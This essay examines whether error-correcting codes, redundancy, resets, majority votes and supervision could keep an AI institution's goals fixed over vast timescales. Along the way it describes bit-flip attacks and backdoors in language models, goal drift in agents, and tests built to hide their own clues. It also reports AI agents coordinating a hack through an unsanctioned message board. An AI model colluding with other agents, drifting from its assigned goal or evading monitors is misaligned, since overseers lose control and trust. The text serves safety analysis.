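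Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs share faults does little to weaken this test. Their programs had to agree on a million inputs, whereas only one input matters here. Two teams can easily make the same geometry mistake, but they are very unlikely to insert the same elaborate, self-copying flaw by accident. An attacker might still corrupt both compilers on purpose. Wheeler therefore suggests repeating the test with several different compilers, or using one much older than A, because the older compiler's makers could hardly have written an attack on a program that did not exist yet. An institution that had built all the world's software for a million years might have no unrelated compiler left to test with.

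Even a perfect match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. If the source code contains a trap, A does too, so someone still has to read the source code. This limitation is greater for AI because a neural network's weights have no source code in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalent is the training program together with its data and random settings. If training gave identical results every time, a tester could repeat it with unrelated tools and compare the weights. A match would show that the weights came from the stated program, data and settings, but not that training this way produces the intended goal.

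### Libraries that do not trust each other

Wheeler's method is an occasional inspection, but an archive also needs routine repairs, and some of the machines taking part may be hostile. LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") deals with this problem for academic journals on the web. About 50 libraries had been testing it since 1999. In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) redesigned its voting to resist powerful attackers who might want to alter or suppress a published article.

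Each library keeps its own copies on a cheap computer. Every few months, the computer holds a poll on each year's run of a journal. It picks a random sample of libraries it has recently encountered, and each one that takes part calculates a fresh digest, or short summary string, from its own copy. If nearly all of them agree with the polling computer's copy, the computer does nothing until the next poll. If nearly all disagree, it fetches a copy from one of them and counts the votes again. Any result in between sets off an alarm for a person to investigate.

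No program in LOCKSS can rewrite every copy. A library changes its copy only after losing its own poll by a landslide, so a false version has to win polls at one library after another to spread. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warn that a single organisation, software program or group of administrators with control over all the copies would threaten them all at once. LOCKSS also relies on agreement between independent participants rather than on a master record.

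Suppose a third of the libraries are hostile and work together, each poll takes ten votes, and a landslide needs eight. A library with a good copy has about a 0.34% chance of drawing eight or more hostile voters. If the attackers always vote against the good copy, they have a 70% chance of setting off an alarm, so they are about 200 times as likely to reveal themselves as to win. If they instead vote honestly until they happen to hold eight of the ten votes, they can fool the library, but it will soon hold another poll. Unless they hold eight votes again, the library will either repair its copy or raise an alarm.

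The system is also slow by design. Each library calls polls on its own timer, so attackers cannot hurry it. Maniatis and colleagues reason that an archive exists to prevent change and never needs to change quickly. Callers and voters must prove that they have done a certain amount of computing for each poll, so one attacker would need a lot of computing power to pose as thousands of libraries. The system also does not rely on reputation, because an attacker could behave well in many unimportant polls and then exploit that trust in an important one.

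In simulations, the system resisted an attacker capable of unlimited sustained effort for decades. Even when a software flaw instantly gave the attacker a third of the libraries, further attacks raised a reader's chance of seeing a damaged copy by at most 3.5 percentage points. The system was very likely to detect an attack capable of permanent damage before that damage occurred, and random faults caused few false alarms.

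Slowness can delay recovery. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* notes that a library may need several rounds of polling to recover from a catastrophic storage failure, unless someone intervenes. A later LOCKSS paper, *Stealth modification versus nuisance attacks in the LOCKSS peer-to-peer digital preservation system*, describes a conflict between defending against silent changes and defending against attackers who only want to cause disruption.

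A long-lived institution could make up for slow repairs by keeping more copies, but it would struggle to match the libraries' independence. Separate organisations run the libraries, the design calls for several independently written versions of the software, and most participants have to be loyal. The libraries also collected their copies from the publisher separately, so their agreement is evidence of what the publisher released. Copies of an AI all descend from one original, so their agreement shows only that the copying was accurate. If the checkers were also copies of one AI, they could easily be all honest or all dishonest, and the ability to survive a hostile third would not help in either case.

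### Who checks the checker

Any checker may be corrupt, which seems to require a second checker, then a third, and so on. A reference copy that no program can write to would end this regress if it lasted forever. But Maniatis and colleagues consider write-once media at least as unreliable as disks, and the discs holding their own software caused the vast majority of errors in their deployed system. So someone has to copy the reference onto new media from time to time, and whoever does so could change it. Signing the reference with a secret key would not solve this, because the key would have to stay secret for just as long. Maniatis and colleagues avoid long-term secrets because such secrets are likely to leak and recovering from a leak is extremely difficult.

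Checkers can also check each other, as the libraries do. No single checker then has to be trusted, but enough of them must be honest. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that a group exchanging unsigned messages can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are traitors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for interpreting an institution's goal. They see advantages in a central interpreter, but it would be a single point of failure, so they propose having several and settling any disagreements before the institution uses the interpretation more widely.

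Another approach is to make the final checker so simple that people can prove it correct. Wheeler points out that a compiler with few features is much easier to verify than one for everyday use, and is good enough for testing others. He advises against using it to build every new version without further testing, because an attacker would then need to corrupt only that compiler. A program that only compares two files could be simpler still, though the proof would have to cover the code and hardware that actually run.

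Such a program could guard a goal file very well, but it could not judge whether a change to the goal was good. If it blocked every change, the institution could never fix an honest mistake in the file. If it allowed some changes, another person or AI would have to decide which, and would need checking too.

Finnveden and colleagues instead propose using correctors that share the institution's goal. By their definition, a system that has a goal makes only accidental mistakes, so none of these correctors would be dishonest. Redundancy deals well with such mistakes when they are independent.

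The reasoning is valid, but it makes honest correction depend on alignment. Coding theory cannot show whether an AI is aligned, and making more copies of a misaligned AI does not help. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution seeking lock-in would face a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. The institution would need only human-level AI, so it would not have to align anything much smarter. If it were dominant, it could ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to understand its own. The AI's values might not have to match the intended ones exactly. They think this version is likely to be solvable with enough time and investment.

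It would still be hard to confirm that the institution had succeeded. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could behave well except on inputs that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to recognise. Thompson's compiler similarly translated almost every program correctly and misbehaved only on particular ones. Error-correcting codes would not catch such behaviour, though closer supervision and tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning might.

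The argument is not circular if the first correctors are aligned, even though they protect the stored goal and the stored goal keeps them aligned. Aligned correctors can make accurate copies of themselves, which can do the same, so the institution would have to solve alignment only once. But each time it retrained or redesigned its correctors, it would risk getting their goals wrong. If it did this once a century, that would be ten billion times in a trillion years. To keep the total risk to 1%, the chance of a lasting mistake would have to be no more than one in a trillion each time.

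## Unchanged bits and unchanged behaviour

Suppose every corrector is honest and every copy of the goal file still matches the original bit for bit after a trillion years. The institution has preserved the goal only if a finite string of bits can hold the whole goal (premise 1) and the goal the AI acts on stays the same as long as the string does (premise 5).

### Two measures of change

The bit distance between two systems is the number of positions at which their stored strings differ. Codes and repair passes control this distance, which coding theorists call the Hamming distance.

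The behavioural distance is the share of situations, over a stated range, in which the two systems decide differently. If two AI judges hear the same 1,000 cases and disagree on 20, their behavioural distance over those cases is 2%. Some situations are more common or more important than others, so in general

behavioural distance = Σ p(s) × d(s),

where p(s) is the weight of situation s, the weights add up to 1, and d(s) is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match. The range has to be part of the definition, because two judges could agree on every traffic offence and disagree about every coup.

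A computer can measure bit distance exactly, even for a petabyte, but behavioural distance is much harder to measure. A system that reads only 1,000 bits before each decision has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs, so testers can try only a sample. If they draw a million situations at random and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the distance over that range is below about three in a million. An institution that makes a million decisions a day could still get about three of them wrong.

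Premise 5 is correct that two digital systems with the same bits, memory and inputs (including any random numbers) will make the same decisions if they run on working machines that follow the same rules. Otherwise, the number of changed bits does not limit how much decisions change, or vice versa. One changed bit can change most decisions, billions of changed bits can leave decisions almost the same, and decisions can change even when no stored bit has changed.

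### One changed bit

On the x86 processors in most desktop computers, the short instruction to jump to another part of a program if two values are equal begins with 01110100. The one to jump if they are not equal begins with 01110101. If the last of these eight bits flips in a program that checks passwords, the program may admit everyone who types a wrong password and reject everyone who types the right one.

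In a neural network, the effect of flipping a single bit in a weight depends partly on which bit it is. Suppose a weight is stored as an eight-bit signed integer with the value 5, or 00000101. Flipping the last bit changes the value to 4, while flipping the first, which carries the sign, changes it to −123.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, measured such effects in three publicly available language models. They used five search methods to find bits that might be damaging, and took 64 from each method. They flipped one bit at a time, gave the model 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions, and restored the original weights before the next test. Added up over the five methods, the flips had these effects:

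| Model | Lost under 10% of its accuracy | Lost 10% to 50% | Lost half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 235 flips | 83 flips | 2 flips |
| Mistral-7B | 197 flips | 3 flips | 120 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B | 315 flips | 2 flips | 3 flips |

Even among bits chosen for their likely harm, most flips did little, but some ruined the model. The effect also depended on the rest of the system. One method's 64 bits included only one that cost Llama half its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues flipped the same 64 positions in three models that combine Llama with image processing, every flip cost at least half. (The tests were different, with open-ended questions about pictures, so the two results are not strictly comparable.)

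Attackers can find bits that do even more damage when flipped. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families for the single most damaging flip. The search took only tens of minutes, and one flip pushed accuracy below random guessing on two standard tests. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for out-of-range values would miss it, but a checksum would detect the change.

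Random flips are a better guide to ordinary hardware faults. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which the researchers flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits at random, roughly 200,000 flips at once. The model rarely failed catastrophically. But when the researchers took some of the trials that ended in collapse and replayed the flips one by one, they found single flips that could cause the collapse alone.

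Behaviour can also change with little or no effect on exam scores. Two models that each get 90% of the questions right can disagree on 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different questions. With one search method, Wang and colleagues found at least 14 flips that reduced Llama's accuracy by less than a tenth but made it give the same answer to more than half the questions, usually "A".

Most of these flips made a model less competent and did not give it a new aim. A model that answers every question with a blank line is broken, and its operators would soon notice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes an older accident at OpenAI that comes closer to goal corruption. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were fine-tuning a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A code change accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and a term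 meant to keep the writing close to ordinary language. The model still wrote fluently, but it was now being trained to get the lowest ratings. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

A computer normally stores a number's sign in one bit, so this reversal was about as small as a change to a goal can be. But it was a programming mistake, not a memory fault, and the finished weights probably differed in a great many bits from those the correct program would have produced.

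None of these cases contradicts premise 5, because some bits did change. But they mean that a low error rate is not enough. With three copies of each bit, about two million bits in Finnveden's petabyte, or one in four billion, would be wrong after a billion years. The damage would depend on which bits they were, so the institution would have to aim for no errors at all, as Finnveden did with five copies.

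### Many changed bits and the same decisions

A system's bits can also change without changing its behaviour, because many strings can describe the same system. Suppose two neurons in a network output a and b, and the next layer calculates 2a + 3b. An engineer can swap the two neurons, along with all their connections, and the next layer will calculate 3b + 2a. The network behaves the same way, but its weights are now in different places in the file.

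A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! possible orders, a number with about 13,000 digits. Reordering the neurons within every layer of a large model could change billions of bits. Rounding might differ slightly, because the computer would add the same numbers in a different order, but the model's decisions would almost always be the same as before.

Reducing the precision of the weights also changes most of the file. Wang and colleagues divided the largest weight in a block by 127 to get a step size, then rounded every weight in the block to the nearest whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 12 steps, or 0.12. A file with 16 bits per weight shrinks to half its length, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the original bit by bit. Engineers often run models at eight bits per weight because the models usually lose very little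 accuracy.

The institution can prevent both kinds of change to a file in a vault by forbidding anyone to reorder or compress it. But over a trillion years it will probably have to move its AI to new kinds of computer, some of which may need a different format. The old checksum won't match the converted file. The institution can calculate a new one and protect the new file just as well, but it first has to establish that the new file does what the old one did.

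Mathematicians could prove that reordering an AI's neurons leaves its behaviour unchanged, apart from the effects of rounding. For reduced precision, the institution would have to compare the two versions by testing them, and tests can cover only a sample of inputs. It could avoid conversion by keeping the original file and writing an emulator, a program that imitates the old computer. But engineers would need a new emulator for each new kind of machine, and an error in the emulator could change what the AI does even though the file stayed the same.

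### The same bits and different decisions

An AI's decision depends on its stored file, the hardware and software that run the file, the contents of its memory, and its current input. Error correction can keep the file fixed, but the other three can change.

Even the meaning of the bits depends on the machine. The byte 10000101 is −123 to a program that treats it as a signed number and 133 to one that treats it as unsigned. Smaller differences come from rounding. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, because the computer has no room for the extra 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results even if neither is faulty. When a language model has two almost equally good choices for the next word, a rounding difference can determine which one it picks, and everything it writes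 afterwards builds on that word. An institution could prevent such differences by fixing the order of every operation, though its computers would run more slowly.

Memory is a larger source of change. An AI can keep the same weights for years while it accumulates notes, records and conversations that affect its decisions. Researchers have measured goal drift in AI agents whose weights stay fixed. The institution could protect the memory with error-correcting codes too, but the codes would also preserve any misleading notes.

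New inputs can show that a goal was never quite what its designers thought. An AI that protects "citizens" may do so perfectly until someone asks it to delete a citizen's digital copy. Its decision may shock the designers even though nothing in the AI has changed, because their tests never covered that case.

The world can also change while a rule stays the same. Suppose an AI has orders to defend all land up to a certain river, and over a few thousand years the river moves. The AI now defends different land. Whether it has departed from its goal depends on whether the founders cared about the river or the land, and they may never have considered the difference.

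Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI carrying out a mission must learn facts about the world and adjust its rules of thumb to new problems. People seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, with no clear boundary around them. If an AI does the same, learning something new could occasionally shift its values.

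They think it plausible that such shifts would be extremely rare. People's values change when they are hungry, as they age, under social pressure, and when they hear new arguments. At least some of these tendencies probably helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but an AI would not need them. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could try to leave them out. And if training produced an AI that explicitly aimed at almost exactly what was rewarded, it is hard to see why training would also favour a tendency to change that aim. This is a good reason to expect less drift than in people, but it does not provide the estimate of the rate of drift that a trillion-year claim requires.

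Not every change in behaviour is an error. An AI that protects a town would be failing at its goal if it learned that a dam was about to burst and kept making the same decisions. A large behavioural distance from the original AI can therefore mean either that the goal has changed or that the AI has learned something important.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that an AI's values have drifted:

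- The AI's new wishes contradict values that the original stated so clearly that any sensible listener would see the conflict.
- A less-informed version of the AI hears an accurate summary of the new wishes or reasoning, and is confident that the newer version has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The AI's judgement depends on something that it agrees should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

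They admit that the second sign is easy to misread, since almost any good decision can sound terrible if the summary leaves out certain facts. They therefore want either a strict definition of an accurate summary or a very high bar for the less-informed version to object. All three signs require judgement about meaning.

### When a goal no longer fits the AI's picture of the world

Learning can also remove from an agent's model the things its goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. If designers define a goal in terms of one ontology and the agent later adopts a better one, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new ontology. He calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent must resolve it before it can make plans.

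His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries. Its new model may not include atoms at all. The file that holds the goal has not changed, but the agent can no longer apply the goal directly.

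De Blanc proposed translating each state of the agent's new model into a state of its old one, and giving the new state the value the agent would have given the old. If the translation is uncertain, the agent averages the values of the possible old states, weighted by their probabilities. A program searches for translations in both directions and adjusts the pair until each model can predict the other as well as possible. For example, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction.

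He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believed the corridor had four locations and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It could see when it was at either end, but the locations in between looked alike. It then discovered that there were five. The program matched the two ends correctly, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The match was less clear for the middle location, the third of five, which the program matched to the old second and third locations with a probability of about one half each. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the old second location, the new middle location would have been worth about half as much as that one, a value that nobody chose. The search could also stop at different results depending on where it started, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. Two agents with identical goal files could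 translate their goals differently if they started the search at different points.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He also considered defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. But designers usually care about the world, not the readings, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its sensors.

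Many ontological crises may be mild. For example, thermostats kept working after quantum theory changed how physicists understand heat. Finnveden and colleagues' example of a rule that civilisation makes its decisions democratically could be much harder to translate. Suppose the stored goal includes "one person, one vote", and a voter makes a thousand digital copies of herself. The institution has to decide whether they have one vote or a thousand. Both answers are consistent with the stored words but lead to very different governments.

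An institution could avoid the problem by building AI systems that never replace their ontology. Such an AI would have to describe every discovery in its old terms, and might become confused if those terms were too limited. Finnveden and colleagues mention the related option of ending all investigation of philosophical questions. Values that reflection would reveal as incoherent could then remain stable, because nobody would reflect on them. Stopping these investigations would protect the institution from its own discoveries, but not from changes in the world that it did not choose.

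### Would a separate values-file solve the problem?

Finnveden and colleagues leave open whether designers could separate an AI's goals cleanly from the rest of its thinking. The goals might be a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The AI could then learn new facts and skills without changing the scores.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Finnveden whether lock-in would be the default if learning could not affect an AI's goals. An institution to keep the goals stable seemed unnecessary in that case, unless the AI also valued being open to correction or was uncertain about its own goals. Finnveden largely agreed. He said that as long as nobody modified the "values-file", people could preserve the AI's goals simply by storing that file with enough redundancy and error correction. The paper's discussion of goal drift would then be mostly irrelevant, though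 the rest would still matter to anyone who doubted that stable AI systems could lead to worldwide lock-in. He said he had mostly been imagining AI systems whose values and thinking are mixed together.

The strong form of the storage argument works best for an AI that keeps its goals in a separate file. The paper's lead author mostly had other kinds of AI in mind, and current language models have no such file.

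Even a separate file needs something to interpret it. An AI of this kind would choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

where U(s) is the score that the file gives to outcome s, and P(s | a) is the AI's estimate of how likely action a is to produce that outcome. The AI improves its estimates as it learns, so its actions will change even if the scores never do. That is how the design is supposed to work. But the outcomes in the file have to be the same ones that the AI makes predictions about. If it starts to describe the world differently, something must connect the new descriptions to the old scores, and that connection is not in the file. The program that uses the scores can also get them wrong. In the OpenAI accident, the raters' judgements were sound, and the code reversed what the training did with them.

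De Blanc suggested that designers could give the AI a family of possible ontologies and translate its goal into each one before turning the AI on. The file would then contain the translations as well as the goal. This would help with any discovery the designers allowed for, but not with physics or social arrangements they had never imagined.

The 2022 paper's alternative is a stored mind, which puts much of the interpreter inside the file. A freshly started copy will not have drifted through years of other work, but it still has to learn enough about each case to judge it. If the world has changed a lot, it may have a great deal to learn, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that this essential information might cause drift. They also note that a complicated case may be summarised in many ways, which could lead to different judgements.

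How serious this is depends on the goal. Preserving democracy takes a lot of interpretation, whereas an AI that only has to keep a certain string of numbers unchanged needs very little, and a separate file would nearly solve its problem. Premise 1 is therefore true of goals in a limited sense. A finite string can hold everything the founders put into it, including a complete mind, but it cannot hold the future facts that the mind will have to apply the goal to.

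### Correcting errors at different levels

A more sweeping objection comes from the debate over *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a forum post by Remmelt, the program coordinator of AI Safety Camp. The post argues that nobody could keep self-sufficient, self-modifying AI safe for people in the long run. One reader replied that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting codes to keep its copies practically free of corruption until the heat death of the universe. Remmelt, drawing on the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry, answered that codes cannot do this.

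Remmelt argues that each level of a computer needs its own kind of error correction. A serious error at one level can pass as valid data at the level below. Redundant copies correct flipped bits, and checksums detect damaged messages. But a message can arrive undamaged and still contain a virus, so programs need protection that recognises viruses. A neural network on a virus-free machine may have learned from data that an attacker designed, and behave badly whenever its input contains a secret trigger.

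He adds that errors become harder to define at higher levels, and that correction takes time. The effects of something an AI has just learned may spread beyond a monitor's reach while the monitor is still measuring them. Backups work well in aircraft, where the software rarely changes, but he doubts they would work as well for systems that constantly rewrite themselves.

Remmelt cites research on "backdoors", hidden triggers that attackers could plant in a neural network. With some backdoors, testers would have no practical way to find even one input on which the altered network and a clean copy behave differently. Comparing the bits of the two networks would expose the change immediately. Error correction can therefore catch some dangerous changes that behavioural tests would miss, provided that the institution has a clean copy.

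Another reader of the post doubted that any of this makes safe AI logically impossible. He argued that people can resist dangerous incentives, and that whole societies can do so for generations. He conceded that this resistance varies in strength, and that most domesticated animals probably become wild again within a few generations of release. But he said a superhuman AI might also be superhumanly robust, and might fail so rarely that nobody would expect a failure "even on geological timescales". He thought Remmelt's arguments could at most show that the problem is unsolvable in practice. Remmelt replied that AI would differ from people in ways that make the comparison unsafe, and that even if the problem were only unsolvable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

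The reply is a reasonable answer to a claim of impossibility, but it gives no mechanism or failure rate. A trillion years is longer than any geological timescale. An AI that failed once every billion years would be far more stable than anything people have built, but it would still fail about a thousand times in a trillion years.

Remmelt's objection also proves less than he wants. Error-correcting codes for bits do not correct errors at higher levels, but engineers found other methods of dealing with damaged messages and many viruses. They first needed a workable definition of an error at each level. For goals, the nearest available definition is the judgement of a mind that already understands the goal.

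## Applying redundancy to decisions

Error correction cannot support premise 5, because an AI that learns can change its behaviour while every stored bit stays correct. Finnveden and colleagues respond by applying redundancy to decisions as well as to bits. The institution they describe would restart AI systems from a tested state, ask several copies to judge hard cases, and have some systems monitor others. Individual systems could then drift occasionally, as long as the institution caught the drift before it did lasting damage.

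### Resets and restarted judges

The simplest safeguard is to reset the AI regularly. After a copy has worked for a set time, the institution shuts it down and starts a new one from the stored original. Resets are meant to counter drift that builds up with experience, and they rely on error correction to keep the original exact.

A reset limits how long drift lasts, but does not make it rarer. Suppose an AI guard has a one-in-a-million chance of drifting on any day. If it runs for a century without a reset, it has about a 3.6% chance of drifting. With daily resets, the chance that the guard on duty has drifted never rises above one in a million. But over a trillion years, a guard would still drift on about 365 million days, so the institution has to make sure that no guard can do irreversible harm in a day. Short runs also make testing easier, because a copy that runs for a day can meet far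 fewer sequences of events than one that runs for a century.

Some jobs need years of accumulated knowledge, so the institution cannot reset every system daily. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose that the institution start the original mind from scratch to decide novel or high-stakes cases, and tell it only what it needs to know. AI systems with ordinary jobs would try to do whatever this more careful process would recommend.

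Doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, and AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. They leave that question open, partly because they want to know what both ethical and unscrupulous rulers could do.

### Different briefings and a majority vote

The institution would start many copies of the original mind and brief each one differently, so that the verdict does not depend on any one summary of the case or order of arguments. The copies could advise on how to brief further copies. They could also discuss the case and then vote.

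The vote would be pointless without different briefings, because eleven identical copies with identical inputs would vote 11 to 0 whether they were right or wrong.

Suppose 30% of the possible briefings would lead the judge to the wrong verdict. A single copy given a random briefing is then wrong 30% of the time. A majority of eleven copies is wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about once in 75,000 cases. But if 60% of briefings would mislead the judge, a majority of eleven copies is wrong about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Voting favors the verdict the judge would reach under most briefings, so it reduces errors from unlucky briefings but doesn't correct a general bias in the judge.

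Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority voting only against drift that is "effectively random", and rely on supervision and testing for the rest.

### Supervision and testing

If the institution replaced an AI that had spent years designing spacecraft with a freshly started copy, it would lose too much knowledge. It would instead give the AI supervisors with less exposure to the subject. In an example from Finnveden and colleagues, AI researchers need approval for every new insight or design from copies of themselves that have spent much less time on the topic. These supervisors might not follow all the work, but they could veto anything catastrophic. This targets drift caused by deep involvement with a subject, because the supervisors have seen less of the material and are less affected by it.

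For a complicated goal, the institution could leave the interpretation to central judges. Supervisors would then check whether every other AI can predict roughly what the judges would say and wants to follow it. They can check the predictions by asking the judges. An AI that wants to follow the judges will also ask them when it is unsure, whereas one that only has similar values of its own might act without asking.

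AI systems would also test copies of one another in simulated crises. A tester at least as capable as the AI it tests should be able to find and remove clues that would reveal the test. This becomes harder if the institution builds more capable systems, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest improving them in small steps and using many testers with more computing power. Testers might also drift after seeing the same information, so a warning from just a few of them could be enough to reset every AI involved. With good tools for reading an AI's internal computations, a supervisor could notice that the AI's goals had changed without seeing the argument that changed them.

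Many human regimes have been quite stable with staff who did not share their goals, so an institution whose AI systems basically share its goals should find it easier to stay stable. But gradual drift is still hard to catch. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that goal drift in current AI agents emerges from actions that each look plausible at the time. A supervisor who approves each step could end up approving a large departure from the goal, and a check at the end might find it only after the AI has done most of the work.

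### What carries over from bits

Error correction needs a discrete set of valid values, a way to detect departures from them, and errors that are mostly independent. All three conditions hold fairly well for bits but less well for judgements.

A memory cell that should hold 1 volt may drop to 0.9, but the computer still reads it as a 1 and can restore the full voltage. Small errors therefore disappear before they add up. An institution can make its judges' verdicts discrete too, by asking for a yes or no. But it can't correct a slightly altered interpretation of "democracy" this way, because it has no list of valid interpretations to round it to. The nearest equivalent is the reset, which restores the whole mind from its stored bits.

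Errors are harder to detect in decisions because judges can reach different verdicts for good reasons. A split vote still shows that a case needs more attention, but if all the judges make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to investigate.

Independence is the hardest of the three conditions to keep. Random events and different briefings affect each copy separately, but every copy starts with any blind spots the original had.

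### Eleven judges for a trillion years

Suppose the institution makes one critical judgement a year, where a mistake would permanently change its goal. Over a trillion years, it would make 10¹² such judgements. To keep the total risk to 1%, the chance of a mistake in each judgement can be at most 0.01/10¹², or 10⁻¹⁴.

Eleven copies with independent errors would easily achieve this. If each copy is wrong once in a thousand cases, the majority is wrong only when at least six copies are. There are 462 ways to choose six copies from eleven, so the probability is about

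462 × (10⁻³)⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Over a trillion years, the total risk is about 0.05%. Nine copies would not be enough, because they would bring it to about 12%.

If every copy makes the same mistake in one case in a million, and there is one case a year, the expected number of failures over a trillion years is 10¹² × 10⁻⁶, or a million. As with any common-cause failure, adding copies would not help.

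The voting record would not reveal the shared errors. Independent errors would cause at least one of the eleven judges to dissent about once every 91 years, but the vote would be unanimous in cases that misled all of them. Only one in a thousand of each judge's errors would be shared, so the judges would look very independent by ordinary statistical standards.

The shared error rate would have to be a hundred million times lower, at 10⁻¹⁴. Testers could establish that with 95% confidence by trying 3 × 10¹⁴ cases without finding a shared failure. At a million cases a day, this would take about 820,000 years, which an institution planning for a trillion years might accept. However, the testers would need a source of correct answers for every case, and that source could not have the same blind spot. The test cases would also have to resemble those the institution will face in the distant future.

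Combining different safeguards could help. If three further checks each independently missed one in a thousand of the shared failures, the rate would fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵. But a less-experienced copy of the same AI probably has the same blind spots as the original, so it is a better check on drift than on mistakes present from the start.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

AI models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and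 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

Shared mistakes also weaken supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself.

A common way to measure the damage to a vote is to estimate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the effective number of votes is

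n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine provided only about 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation could provide no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

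Newer models still have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they provided only about 1.4 effective votes. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones provided 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right less often than the majority of those three (91.5% compared with 93.3%). Adding worse judges for diversity can therefore reduce accuracy.

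The effective number of votes is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. In the trillion-year example, the correlation between two judges' errors is only about 0.001, hundreds of times lower than in these experiments. The eleven judges would count as 10.9 effective votes but would still fail a million times.

Smaller tests have found shared errors of this kind. In *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how well language models judge plausibility, all eleven evaluator set-ups got the same 5 of 30 items wrong, so no method of counting their votes could have corrected those items. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

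Letting judges discuss a case might bring out such answers. But in *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, no group that debated did better than its strongest member did alone. These were yes-or-no judgements by weak models, so stronger models might gain more from debate.

Judges also have to remain separate for their votes to count as independent evidence. OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, as the AI evaluation organisation METR describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but some 700 of them joined the attack.

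### Measured goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in language-model agents whose weights never changed. Each agent managed investments in a simulated fund, with written instructions to either maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news articles and emails favouring the other goal, though none directly told it to switch. The researchers measured the share of its budget that each agent invested as instructed, both with and without this pressure. A drift score of 0.2 meant that the share was 20 percentage points lower under pressure.

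The test covered four models and 20 random variations of the simulation. When the goal was stated briefly, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profits. Telling an agent that its assigned goal was its only one and that it should completely ignore the other removed nearly all the drift.

Agents did worse in a second test, where they had to seek profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 of these runs, but it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

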